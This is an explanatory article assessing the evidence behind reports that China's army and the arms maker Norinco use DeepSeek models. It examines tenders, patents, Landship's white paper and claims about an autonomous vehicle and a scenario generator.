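# Reports that China's army and the arms maker Norinco use DeepSeek models

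## What was reported, and what kinds of evidence are involved?

Since early 2025, journalists, think tanks and US officials have reported that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are seeking or using artificial intelligence models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They have also reported that a self-driving military vehicle from Norinco (China North Industries Group), a state-owned arms maker, runs on one of these models. The best-known report is a Reuters investigation of 27 October 2025, *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*. Baptista and Potkin (2025) began by reporting that Norinco had unveiled the vehicle in February, that it was "powered by DeepSeek", and that it could do combat-support work on its own at 50 kilometres per hour. Newspapers including The Jerusalem Post and the Taipei Times ran the same text.

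Those opening lines combine several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check that Norinco showed a vehicle, because it did so at a public arms fair. Checking whether the vehicle drives itself at that speed would require a track test. Checking whether it runs a DeepSeek model, and what the model does, would require examining software that visitors to the fair could not see. Reuters did not report that the PLA had bought the vehicle.

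### DeepSeek and open weights

DeepSeek, founded in 2023 and based in Hangzhou, makes large language models, which are AI models that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. *DeepSeek*, Bergmann's explainer for IBM, points out that the company, its models and the chatbot that runs on them share a name, which causes confusion. The difference matters for claims about an army because an officer who types a question into the chatbot sends it to DeepSeek's servers, while a unit that runs a DeepSeek model on its own servers sends the company nothing.

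The second arrangement is possible because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025) released R1, which it described as performing on a par with OpenAI's o1. It released the weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material so long as they keep the copyright notice. It also released six smaller models that were trained on R1's outputs and need less computing power to run.

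Anyone can download such a model, copy it to a machine with no internet connection and use it there for years. The user needs no account or contract, and the maker receives no record of the prompts. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) explained that an army can therefore specify a commercial model for an isolated network. A contractor can also train the model further on military documents, rename it and build it into a product. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, judged models altered in these ways far harder to trace than equipment.

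An earlier DeepSeek licence prohibited military use. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of software licences, includes the clause that barred users from the purposes listed in an attachment. According to ConductAtlas' *Use-Based Restrictions (Attachment A)*, the list had eleven entries, including military applications. The MIT License has no such list. The change to the MIT License probably made little practical difference to the PLA, because a licence does not physically prevent anyone from using the software, and a company cannot detect violations if it cannot see who runs its model.

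A Chinese military unit's use of a DeepSeek model would not show that DeepSeek helped the unit or even knew about it. The allegation that the company itself supported the military needs separate evidence. Open weights also make military use harder for outside researchers to study, because a free download leaves no sales record. Researchers must rely mostly on what the army, its suppliers and its universities choose to publish.

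### Chronology

- 17–21 February 2025: Norinco showed a vehicle with the label CS/VP16B at IDEX, an arms fair in Abu Dhabi.
- February 2025: Landship, a Chinese self-driving company, published a white paper on military uses of DeepSeek. On 27 February it announced that it had put DeepSeek into the vehicle, which it called the P60.
- Early 2025: Asia Times' *China explores military applications with DeepSeek* reported Landship's statements in English and connected the P60 with the vehicle on Norinco's stand.
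- 23 June 2025: A senior US State Department official, whom Reuters (2025) did not name, accused DeepSeek of willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* is one of the reprints.
- 27 October 2025: Reuters published its investigation. On the same day the Jamestown Foundation, a defence policy think tank in Washington, released its own study. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of PLA purchasing documents in six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek models.
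- 28 January 2026: Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, reported on a letter from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, about help that the US chipmaker Nvidia had given DeepSeek.
- February 2026: Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of more than 9,000 PLA purchasing requests. This was Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*.
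- April 2026: Two of the same researchers described PLA requests for DeepSeek models in particular: McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.
- Summer 2026: Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese models on the outputs of American ones, as AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) relayed on 1 August.
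- October 2026: The United States banned DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies, and China objected, according to Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026).
- 20 November 2026: The two House committees published their joint report, which cites newer PLA notices that name DeepSeek.

### How Reuters worked in October 2025

Baptista and Potkin reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, including some from the previous two years. They found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek models, but only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model family. The Chinese defence ministry, DeepSeek, Norinco, and the universities and defence firms behind the patents and papers did not respond to requests for comment.

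Reuters acknowledged the limits of this method. How the systems work and how far China has deployed them are state secrets. According to the text in The Jerusalem Post, Reuters "couldn't establish if all the products had been built", and patents do not necessarily describe working technology. Reuters also could not find out whether anyone had fulfilled a November 2024 PLA tender for robot dogs that scout in groups, and it could not verify one university's account of how fast its DeepSeek-based planning system ran.

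Reuters attached no such caution to its statements about the vehicle. It supported them by noting that Communist Party officials had promoted the P60 in press statements, and cited no patent, tender or test for it. The claim that the vehicle is "powered by DeepSeek" therefore relies little on the investigation's hundreds of documents.

The two publications of 27 October are also not fully independent of each other. Jamestown gave Reuters its study in advance, and Reuters quoted Sunny Cheung, who co-wrote it, on trends in PLA purchasing. Reuters saw a dozen DeepSeek tenders itself, which corroborates the basic finding, but it could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, as the copy in the Taipei Times also records.

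### What each kind of evidence can prove

Seven kinds of evidence bear on these reports, from weakest to strongest: marketing, research papers, patents, tenders, contract awards, delivery and fielding (regular use by military units). This order roughly follows a system's development from idea to military use, and most projects are never fielded.

Landship released its white paper to promote its services, according to Reuters, so the paper proves only what the company wants customers to believe. Promotional material may be accurate, and a firm that sells to an army has some reason to avoid being caught in an outright lie. But the firm chooses the wording, and readers can't check the claims. Promotional papers also tend to present plans alongside existing products. The white paper that Asia Times described included a timetable for the rest of 2025, with tests of DeepSeek-powered drones due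 in September. Until someone reports on those tests, the timetable is evidence only of intent.

A research paper shows that named people at a named institution worked on an idea. If it reports an experiment, it also shows that a system ran at least once, under conditions the researchers chose. Many papers on military AI contain no experiment and only argue for what a model could do. An article by officers at a PLA university is evidence of interest inside the army, while one from a civilian university may reflect little more than what its authors hoped to get funded.

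A patent filing is treated here as slightly stronger evidence than a paper because it costs money and commits the applicant to a specific design. The difference is small, and sometimes a paper is stronger, since an outsider can learn more from a careful experiment than from a patent on a machine that nobody has built. An application is also weaker evidence than a granted patent, and even a grant certifies that an invention is new, not that anyone uses it.

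A tender is a public notice in which a purchaser, here a PLA unit or institute, states what it wants. If a notice names DeepSeek, someone in the army wanted it enough to write it into a requirement, which is much better evidence of military demand than any brochure. But it isn't evidence of adoption. Probasco and colleagues wrote that the notices in their collection "do not reveal whether the proposals produced workable solutions that were adopted". Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which the researchers took as a sign of experiments and prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Their data end in December 2024, before R1 came out, so the study is more useful for judging PLA tenders as evidence in general than for assessing the demand for DeepSeek that followed.

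Public tenders can understate or overstate the PLA's use of DeepSeek. They omit classified purchases, but a notice may lead to no purchase, and some only disclose an intention to buy. Outsiders also mostly have to trust the researchers' reading of the notices. Those that Probasco and colleagues quote are no longer online, and CSET left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, though it invites readers to ask about them.

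Even specialists sometimes conflate requests with deployment. McFaul and Bresnick wrote that their findings show the PLA "deploying" commercial models for military use, but the evidence they present consists of requests. Near the end of the same piece, they acknowledged that public procurement documents do not allow comprehensive claims about the adoption of military AI, which is the more defensible statement.

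A contract award shows that the army chose a supplier and committed money. It names the winner and usually gives a price, so researchers can investigate the supplier. In another study, CSET used award notices to do this and found that "nontraditional vendors", firms from outside the established defence industry, had won 764 AI-related contracts, more than any other category of supplier. Cheung and Lau reported that private companies had won most of the contracts to build tools around DeepSeek's models. An award does not show that the winner finished the work or that the result was any good. Award notices also need close reading, because a contract for servers that could run DeepSeek is different from a contract for a DeepSeek application.

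Delivery means that the buyer received the product. An acceptance notice, a final payment or a photograph of the system at a base would show it. Armies seldom publish these for software, and a language model on a closed network offers nothing to photograph. Reuters had the tender notice for the robot dogs, for example, but could not learn whether any arrived.

Showing that a system has been fielded takes still more evidence, because a unit can receive a system, try it for a month and then stop using it. Good evidence would be repeated appearances in exercises, training manuals written for units that already have the system, or accounts from the people who operate it. Such evidence sometimes exists for hardware. For example, Chinese state media have released images of military drills that at least show armed robot dogs made by Unitree among soldiers. There is little comparable evidence for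 DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau mentioned pilots under way but called adoption "nascent", and IANS noted that the House committees had identified no live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek. The committees' report has a classified annex, so its public part may not contain everything they know.

Statements by officials have no fixed place in this order, because the public cannot tell whether an official has seen intelligence about a delivery or has only counted tenders. Reuters could not independently verify the procurement records that the State Department official cited in June 2025, according to the copy of its report on NDTV.

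## Does the vehicle shown by Norinco run on DeepSeek?

The claim comes from a supplier, Landship, not from Norinco. Landship announced on 27 February, six days after the IDEX fair closed, that it had put DeepSeek into the P60. According to Asia Times, Landship said the P60 combines its own civilian self-driving software with "military-use" language models from DeepSeek, which together would process information and make decisions in complex surroundings. The term "military-use" is odd, since the models DeepSeek publishes are general-purpose. The Asia Times article does not name the model or give any test results.

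Even in this statement, Landship does not claim that DeepSeek drives the vehicle. If a language model did the driving, Landship would have had little reason to list its own self-driving software as the other component. The natural reading is that Landship's software drives the vehicle and the language model does something else.

### Two names for one vehicle

Asia Times used online footage to match the P60 to the CS/VP16B on Norinco's stand. P60 is Landship's name for the vehicle. Eight months later, Baptista and Potkin called it the "Norinco P60" in their Reuters article, combining the arms maker's name with the supplier's product name. Their information therefore probably came, directly or indirectly, from Landship's publicity rather than Norinco's display. Later in the article, as carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters described Landship as a company that integrates AI systems into military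 vehicles "including Norinco's", but did not mention that Landship had announced the DeepSeek integration.

Reuters instead cited press statements by Communist Party officials, whom it neither named nor quoted. They may have been local officials in Chongqing. Asia Times credited its photograph of the vehicle to liangjiang.gov.cn, the website of Liangjiang New Area, a development zone in that city. Landship has one of its two centres in Yubei, a district that the zone partly covers. Chinese local governments often publicise firms in their area, and most senior local officials belong to the party. If the statements came from the zone, they add little, because its officials would have learned from the company what software the vehicle contained. But the photo credit is weak evidence that they came from there, and Reuters may have relied on other officials.

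Landship could plausibly have got onto Norinco's stand through its sister company, IDriverPlus. Zhang Dezhao and other self-driving specialists from Tsinghua University founded Landship in 2012 and IDriverPlus in 2015. The two firms share the Xingji brand, and Wang Xiao is chief technology officer of IDriverPlus and general manager of Landship. According to Asia Times, IDriverPlus signed an agreement in October 2024 to develop all-terrain unmanned rescue vehicles with Harbin No.1 Jiqi Manufacture Group, a Norinco subsidiary.

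A vehicle that can carry casualties fits that description well, though Asia Times does not link the agreement to the CS/VP16B specifically. The connection makes it credible that Landship or its sister firm supplied the vehicle's self-driving software. It is much weaker evidence that the vehicle uses DeepSeek, because the partners signed three months before R1 came out.

### The vehicle at the fair

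The fullest description of the exhibit comes from a trade report, Army Recognition's *China expands its Lynx family with the new CS/VP16B 6x6 unmanned all-terrain*. The CS/VP16B is a light six-wheeled vehicle with a combat weight of 2,400 kg and a payload of up to 1,000 kg. It carries supplies and equipment and can evacuate two wounded soldiers. Its hybrid engine gives it a range of 200 km, including 20 km on electric power alone. It can drive itself at 50 km/h, or an operator can control it from up to 2 km away over a video link that adapts to weak network coverage.

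Army Recognition described the vehicle, including its speed of 50 km/h, without mentioning DeepSeek or any other language model. Reuters later reported the same speed next to the DeepSeek claim.

The vehicle could have had the model despite the omission, because trade reporters at arms fairs rely heavily on display boards and brochures, which might have been printed before the software was added. Still, R1 had caused a slump in US shares only weeks earlier, so an exhibitor with a DeepSeek model working inside a vehicle would have had good reason to advertise it. Army Recognition connected the vehicle to DeepSeek only after the Reuters investigation, when its article *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations* presented the CS/VP16B as an "example of a carrier" for such software.

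Norinco had also shown unmanned versions of the vehicle much earlier. In October 2021, *China displays family of unmanned Lynx high-mobility vehicles* (Cranny-Evans) described a company video of armed and unarmed versions under remote control. People in PLA uniforms worked in pairs with hand-held controllers and backpack transmitters, and one of each pair may have driven while the other operated the weapon. The armed versions carried guided missiles, rockets or a 120 mm mortar.

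DeepSeek did not exist in 2021. The version at IDEX added self-driving and hybrid propulsion to a vehicle that Norinco could already operate without anyone on board. Companies built self-driving software for years before they could add large language models to it, so the CS/VP16B would be a complete product without DeepSeek.

### Landship's white paper

Landship described its plans for DeepSeek in a Chinese-language white paper on military uses of DeepSeek, dated February 2025. A document-sharing site's stamp on one copy shows that a user downloaded it on 11 February, so Landship had finished the paper within about three weeks of R1's release and at least six days before IDEX opened.

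The paper is a sales document that ends with an invitation to partners, a contact for enquiries and the addresses of Landship's two centres. Landship lists a wide range of uses, including drones that choose their own targets, patrol ships, electronic jamming, counter-attacks on hackers and simulated opponents for training. For ground vehicles, it claims that DeepSeek can sense terrain and obstacles, plan a route and select a weapon. It gives no test results for these uses. The paper does not mention the P60, Norinco or the fair.

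Some of the claims do not fit any model that DeepSeek had released. Landship credits DeepSeek with encrypting military data, but a language model is not an encryption method. It also claims that DeepSeek continually updates its own parameters as new battlefield data arrive, but the published weights stay fixed until someone retrains the model. Landship praises the model's step-by-step reasoning in the opening chapter for making decisions easier to explain, yet the chapter on challenges lists poor explainability as an obstacle to commanders' trust. Haver (2025) warned in *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence tools for the security company Recorded Future, that firms selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate what they can do, and the same warning applies to a firm that sells software for vehicles.

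The most useful page is the research plan near the end, because there Landship had to distinguish what it hoped to do from what it had done. The plan has six items and five dates, the earliest of which is March 2025 and the latest December:

- get R1 running on Huawei's MDC, a computer for self-driving vehicles, and demonstrate language understanding and decision support at 5 Hz (five times a second);
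- get Janus-Pro 7B, a DeepSeek model that can interpret images, running on the same computer at 1 Hz;
- demonstrate off-road self-driving with the MDC and DeepSeek;
- demonstrate a four-rotor drone that uses DeepSeek to recognise camouflaged targets;
- demonstrate a system that takes a mission in ordinary language and breaks it into tasks;
- move the software to two smaller Chinese chips.

The R1 item comes first, in March. Asia Times presented the timetable as Huawei's goals for 2025, but the page's heading is "Landship research plan". Asia Times also left the off-road driving and mission-planning items out of its list of dates and split the single drone item between September and December. The omission matters because off-road driving is closest to what Reuters described.

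Landship was also looking for help with that item, and listed off-road "end-to-end" driving based on DeepSeek among the six subjects on which it invited cooperation. In an end-to-end system, a neural network turns sensor data into driving commands without separate hand-built stages in between. The planned demonstration would pair such a network with a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text about them. In the usual version of this design, the first network drives and the second, slower model provides guidance, so even the finished demonstration might not have had a language model controlling the vehicle.

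In the second week of February, Landship still counted running R1 on the vehicle computer as future work and was seeking partners for off-road driving. The vehicle went on display days later. For it to have driven itself with DeepSeek, Landship would have had to complete both pieces of work, install the result and ship the vehicle ahead of its own timetable.

### How far the vehicle travels between outputs

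The target rates in the plan allow a rough check on what the models could do in a moving vehicle. At 50 km/h, the vehicle would travel 13.9 metres a second. It would therefore cover 2.8 metres between language model outputs at five outputs a second, and 13.9 metres between image readings at one reading a second. A steering controller running 50 times a second, an ordinary rate, would issue a new command every 28 centimetres.

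These figures may make the language model look faster than it is, because Landship did not define an output. If it meant a complete decision, 2.8 metres is right. If it meant a token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step, a short reply of 20 tokens would take four seconds, and the vehicle would travel 56 metres in that time. R1 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, often using hundreds of tokens. At five tokens a second, 200 tokens of reasoning would take 40 seconds, and the vehicle would travel more than half a kilometre in that time.

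Landship's targets suggest that the models suited slower jobs than steering, though Landship did not state this. A vehicle that swerves around a rock or corrects a skid on loose ground needs a new command within a fraction of a second. It can wait a few seconds for a model to turn a spoken order into a list of stops, or to report that the track ahead looks flooded. At a walking pace of 5 km/h, reading one image a second means one reading every 1.4 metres, which might be enough for cautious driving, but the claim about Norinco's vehicle concerns 50 km/h.

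The size of DeepSeek's full models also makes it less likely that the vehicle runs on one. Specialists at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy, whose work Cheung and Lau summarise, concluded that R1 is too large to use in the field on small autonomous platforms. They preferred V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, because they considered it more compact. This preference is puzzling, since the full versions of V3 and R1 are the same size, but their objection to R1 is sound. If Landship did put a version of R1 into a 2,400 kg vehicle, it most likely used one of the much smaller models trained on R1's outputs, which reason less well than R1 itself.

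### The case for an early integration

The white paper does not show that Landship's announcement was false. At least 16 days passed between the two, and a small team can do a lot with open weights in that time. An engineer can download one of the smaller models and have it answering typed questions on an ordinary computer the same day. The dates in the research plan may also be for polished demonstrations of work that had already begun. And although Landship planned for Huawei's MDC, the P60 may have carried a different computer that ran the software more easily.

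Landship also announced that it had put DeepSeek into the P60, which is a type of vehicle. Its engineers could have installed a DeepSeek model after the fair, either in another P60 in China or in the exhibited one once it returned. The announcement would then be true even though the vehicle shown in Abu Dhabi had no DeepSeek software during the fair.

An early, limited integration by the end of February is therefore quite possible. The evidence that DeepSeek was driving the vehicle is much weaker. Landship is the only company known to have described the integration, and it had a product to sell. Neither Reuters nor Asia Times quoted Norinco as saying that its vehicle used DeepSeek. Norinco and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions, but that is poor evidence either way because firms in the arms trade often ignore such questions.

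### What "powered by" can mean

Software companies call a product "powered by" a model whether the model provides nearly all of its functions, as in a chatbot, or only a minor one, such as a help function or a voice menu. Readers who see the phrase applied to a vehicle that moves on its own at 50 km/h will naturally assume that the model does the driving, but Landship's announcement is also compatible with a minor role.

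DeepSeek's most likely role in the P60 is to translate people's orders for the self-driving software. A soldier might tell the vehicle to take ammunition to one position and bring two wounded back from another. The language model would turn the order into a sequence of destinations and tasks, and Landship's software would then plan the path and steer. This would suit a supply vehicle, and it matches the mission-planning demonstration in the white paper. But in February 2025 that demonstration was also still listed as future work, and Landship did not publicly describe a P60 carrying out such an order.

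The evidence shows only that Landship said it had put DeepSeek models into the P60, and that it described their purpose only as information processing and decision-making. "Powered by DeepSeek" is therefore too strong a description of the vehicle on Norinco's stand.

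## What do the military's purchasing documents and research show?

The evidence that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models is much stronger than the evidence about the P60, because most of it comes from the army's own purchasing notices. Units began naming DeepSeek in these notices within weeks of R1's release. The notices are less reliable evidence of how many DeepSeek tools the army now has, and the published counts are easy to misread.

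### Counting the notices

Baptista and Potkin counted tenders for their Reuters investigation, while Cheung and Lau counted purchasing documents of any type. Recorded Future (2025) and the State Department official who spoke to Reuters in June 2025 counted references to DeepSeek in the full text of Haver's study of intelligence tools.

| Who counted | Figure | What they counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
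| Baptista and Potkin, in The Jerusalem Post | a dozen | PLA tenders that indicated use of DeepSeek models | 2025, to October |
| Cheung and Lau | "dozens" | separate PLA documents that called for tools based on DeepSeek models | six months of 2025 |
| Recorded Future | over 150 | references in PLA and defence-industry documents, with some documents counted more than once | February to late May 2025 |
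| US official, in Reuters | more than 150 | references in PLA and defence-industry records | not stated |

One purchase can produce a notice of intent, a tender, a correction and an award, each of which may name DeepSeek. A hundred and fifty references could therefore come from a few dozen purchases, so the figures do not contradict each other. They also cannot be added together or compared to show a trend, since they cover different months and buyers. Cheung told Reuters that DeepSeek notices had accelerated through 2025, but he and Lau did not publish monthly totals.

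The two figures of 150 probably come from the same source. Recorded Future dated its report 17 June 2025, six days before the official's remarks appeared, and the official described the records in almost the same terms. The official may have read the report, or both may have used the same data. Either way, the official's figure adds little evidence beyond the company's, and Reuters could not verify it.

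It is also hard to say what share of PLA purchasing these documents represent. Cheung and Lau estimate that the PLA's purchasing platform carries around 25,000 notices a day, for goods of every kind. That would be about 4.5 million in six months, and a few dozen would be a tiny share of them. But Datenna, a company that sells data on China, drew on 850,000 PLA purchasing records since 2020 for its report *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), or only about 400 a day. Datenna may hold a small part of the total, or the larger figure may include listings that Datenna would not count as separate records.

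Requests for AI make a better comparison. Probasco and colleagues found more than 9,000 from 2023 and 2024, before R1 existed, or about 2,250 every six months. If the PLA kept up that rate in 2025, 50 documents naming DeepSeek would be about 2% of its AI requests over six months. DeepSeek's share of language-model requests would be higher, because the 9,000 also include requests for robots, virtual-reality equipment and data systems.

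DeepSeek's lead over its Chinese rivals is better established than any of the totals. In the tenders that Reuters saw, references to DeepSeek outnumbered those to Alibaba's Qwen by twelve to one. Recorded Future also found significantly more references to DeepSeek than to Qwen or to ChatGLM, a model family from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. But a unit that asks for DeepSeek may end up running a modified Alibaba model, because DeepSeek made four of the six small models it released with R1 by training versions of Qwen on R1's outputs.

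### What PLA units asked for

The most detailed examples come from McFaul and Bresnick's article of April 2026. In August 2025 a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Most of this is office work that any large organisation might give a language model. Flight-path analysis and image comparison are closer to intelligence work, and a language model would probably need separate software to do either well.

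Other requests were more plainly military. One was for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and another was for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range, a closed network on which people practise attacking and defending computers. The range had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick reasonably took this as a sign that the PLA is exploring the models for cyber operations, but the purchase was for training.

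A buyer who asks for "DeepSeek and other large models" may also be using the name loosely. DeepSeek was the most talked-about AI company in China in the spring of 2025, and an officer writing a requirement could have used its name to mean a good model that the unit can run itself. A supplier could meet such a requirement with a product that makes very little use of DeepSeek's models.

The PLA was already pursuing many of these functions before R1 came out, and DeepSeek gave it a cheap new component for them. Probasco and colleagues found requests from 2023 and 2024 for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and for tools to generate deepfakes and to predict political events from news and social media.

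In the most technically detailed request, from May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow companies to export to China. It wanted to use the chips with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, presumably of how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. The numbers in the models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

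"DeepSeek-70B" is almost certainly the largest of the six small models released with R1. DeepSeek made it by training Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on R1's outputs. If so, the laboratory was requesting American chips to run a model derived from an American one.

The number of chips suggests that the laboratory planned to do more than query the models. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Sixteen would provide 1,280 gigabytes, enough to train the model further on the laboratory's own data or to run large physical simulations alongside it. It is unknown whether the laboratory ever received the chips.

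McFaul and Bresnick chose these examples to illustrate an argument about export controls, and they did not say how many DeepSeek requests they chose from. Such an article is more likely to include unusual requests than routine ones, so the examples are better evidence of the range of what units wanted than of the typical purchase. They announced a fuller study of the PLA's language-model purchases, which could include that count.

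### Who won the contracts

Cheung and Lau suggested that private companies won most of the PLA's DeepSeek contracts because they respond faster than state-owned ones to changes in technology. The policy analyst Charles Sun made a similar argument in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), an article in The Diplomat that was copied on QOSHE. He argued that when anyone can download the model, suppliers compete on how quickly they can adapt it and deliver a working system, and that small firms are good at this.

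Private firms are less dominant in military AI as a whole. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 and concludes that state-owned enterprises and research institutes with long-standing PLA ties still lead. Yet according to Sun's account of the same study, nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were nontraditional vendors. Both findings can be true if many small firms each win a few contracts while the biggest winners are mostly state bodies.

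Researchers have described Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a 266-person firm in Shanxi province, more fully than any other private supplier. Cheung and Lau reported that it had won one of the PLA's biggest DeepSeek contracts. It is cleared for classified projects and builds its computers mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. Its defence contracts, worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million US dollars), appear to provide a large share of its revenue. Because those contracts are for AI hardware, 100 Trust may have sold the army servers that can run DeepSeek's models but no DeepSeek application.

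On 8 February 2026 the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force banned 100 Trust from all military purchasing for one year for submitting falsified materials in a bid. According to QOSHE's copy of Sun's article, the ban also covers the firm's legal representative and its bidding agent. Sun does not identify the bid, so the falsified materials may have been unrelated to DeepSeek, and the ban does not show that the firm's earlier products failed.

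It does make a contract weaker evidence of capability, since a firm that falsifies a bid may have won work it cannot do. In 2024, the PLA barred another AI supplier, the simulation company Huaru, for three years over bidding violations, according to 王 (2025), in *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探*, a chapter on civilian technology in the PLA from a Taiwanese defence institute. These penalties also show that the army checks at least some of what its suppliers tell it.

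### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

According to a Reuters investigation republished by The Jerusalem Post, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios, each with its own terrain and deployment of forces, in 48 seconds. They said a conventional planning team would take 48 hours.

That works out to about 208 scenarios a second for the machine and one every 17 seconds for the humans. The human rate is the stranger of the two, because a planning team cannot seriously assess a battle in 17 seconds, let alone keep up that pace for two days and nights. The figures also look chosen for effect rather than measured, since 48 seconds against 48 hours makes the machine exactly 3,600 times faster.

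Chinese accounts from the time of the announcement suggest a different comparison. GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025), which cites the university's website, reported that Professor Fu Yanfang's team had automated the *generation* of scenarios for military simulations. According to the article, a traditional commander takes 48 hours "to arrange", while the AI can "reconstruct 10,000 possibilities" in 48 seconds. The headline of *Chinese university unveils new DeepSeek-based simulated military scenario generator* (2025), from the state newspaper Global Times, also describes a generator.

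A scenario in a military simulation sets out the forces present, their positions, their orders and the events that will occur. Generating a scenario means filling in those details, while assessing it means running the battle and judging the result, which is much harder. By using the word "assess", Reuters therefore probably credited the system with more than the university did.

The wording in GMT8 Press is also unclear about whether the 48 hours covers all 10,000 scenarios or just one. A single scenario is more believable, because a staff officer might well need two days to build a detailed one by hand. At that rate, 10,000 would take a team almost 55 years of continuous work. The machine's advantage would then look far larger, but the comparison would be between one carefully built scenario and thousands of unknown quality. dev.ua's *Chinese scientists have created an AI military scenario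 generator*, which relays the Global Times story, applies the 48 hours to the whole set. The English text in GMT8 Press can't settle the question, because it is rough and wrongly places the university among the "Seven Sons", a group of seven defence-linked universities.

DeepSeek's model may have done only a small part of the work. If it wrote out every scenario in 300 tokens, a short paragraph or two, it would have to produce 62,500 tokens a second, which would take several powerful AI servers. A design that needs less computing power would have the model turn a commander's description into one or a few templates, then use ordinary software to vary the weather, positions and numbers of troops. Such software can produce 10,000 variations in under a second.

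If the system also plays out the battles, it presumably uses a simulator to do so. GMT8 Press reported that the team and its partner companies had built a simulation system based on AFSIM, an American program that military analysts use to model weapons and conflicts. Adding a language model to it is sensible, and Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American defence laboratory, has described doing the same to make war games more efficient. The language model makes the simulator easier to set up, while the simulator calculates who can detect and hit whom.

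Speed matters less to a planner than the quality of the scenarios. None of the accounts includes data on how many of the 10,000 scenarios differ in ways that matter, how many are physically possible, or whether experts rate them as highly as scenarios made by hand. The researchers did not present the system as finished. Their list of future work includes more trustworthy ways of keeping humans involved and learning from "battlefield validation".

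Reuters also reported that Beihang University, known for its military aviation research, filed a patent application in 2025 for using DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions when it targets "low, slow, small" threats. The phrase is military shorthand for drones and light aircraft, so the swarm would be defending against other drones. A language model could plausibly help divide targets among the swarm before an engagement, but it would be slow for the final seconds of an interception. The filing only weakly supports Reuters' statement that the university "is using" DeepSeek for this.

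### Enthusiasm and doubt inside the PLA

PLA researchers have published both praise and criticism of DeepSeek's models. According to Cheung and Lau's summary, supporters mostly cite low cost and independence. They say the models need less computing power, so the army can run them on Chinese chips that are less advanced than the best foreign ones. Supporters want to use the models on drones, unmanned boats and forward fire-control posts, which have little electric power and may lose contact with headquarters when an enemy jams their signals. Specialists at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA institution, see the models as especially useful in electronic warfare, where a model could combine radar, satellite and drone data for a commander.

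Some of the numbers behind this case are weak. According to one NUDT paper, DeepSeek's design cuts the energy used in training by roughly 40% compared with models in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. But training happens once, in a data centre, so the saving doesn't affect whether a drone can carry the finished model. Another paper puts DeepSeek at about one-eighth the size of GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has never published. That figure may count only the 37 billion parameters that R1 and V3 use for each token. The computer still has to store all 671 billion, which takes hundreds of gigabytes of memory, far more than a small drone could carry.

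Specialists at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy preferred V3 to R1 for small platforms, but V3 reasons less deeply. The critics' most serious objection is that it sometimes produced unstable or high-risk tactical outputs, such as assigning targets too aggressively. An error rate that is tolerable in a translation tool could get people killed in a targeting aid. Evaluators at defence institutes also noted that response times fluctuated and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress.

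They also complained that the tests used small samples, though Cheung and Lau do not give the sample sizes. A model that gives no dangerous advice in 20 trials could still have a true rate of dangerous advice as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure.

Cheung and Lau describe a debate in which some powerful institutions back DeepSeek and others are sceptical, but their footnotes suggest that many of the same researchers both want to use the models and doubt that they are ready. The NUDT paper with the 40% figure is also their source for worries about data leaks, manipulation of open-source code and decisions that no one can explain. The paper on DeepSeek's size and its suitability for drones is also one of their two sources for the technical criticisms.

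Supporters propose verification shared across several sites, watermarks that make outputs traceable, and stronger login checks. These would help against leaks and tampering, but they would not stop an untampered model from giving an authorised officer bad tactical advice. Only testing on realistic cases could reveal that problem.

Researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities raised similar doubts in June 2024, before R1's release. They wrote that language models invented facts too often to be used directly in open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information. Haver, who reports their work, judged that the PLA was therefore turning to models with extra training for intelligence tasks.

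### Military users of DeepSeek

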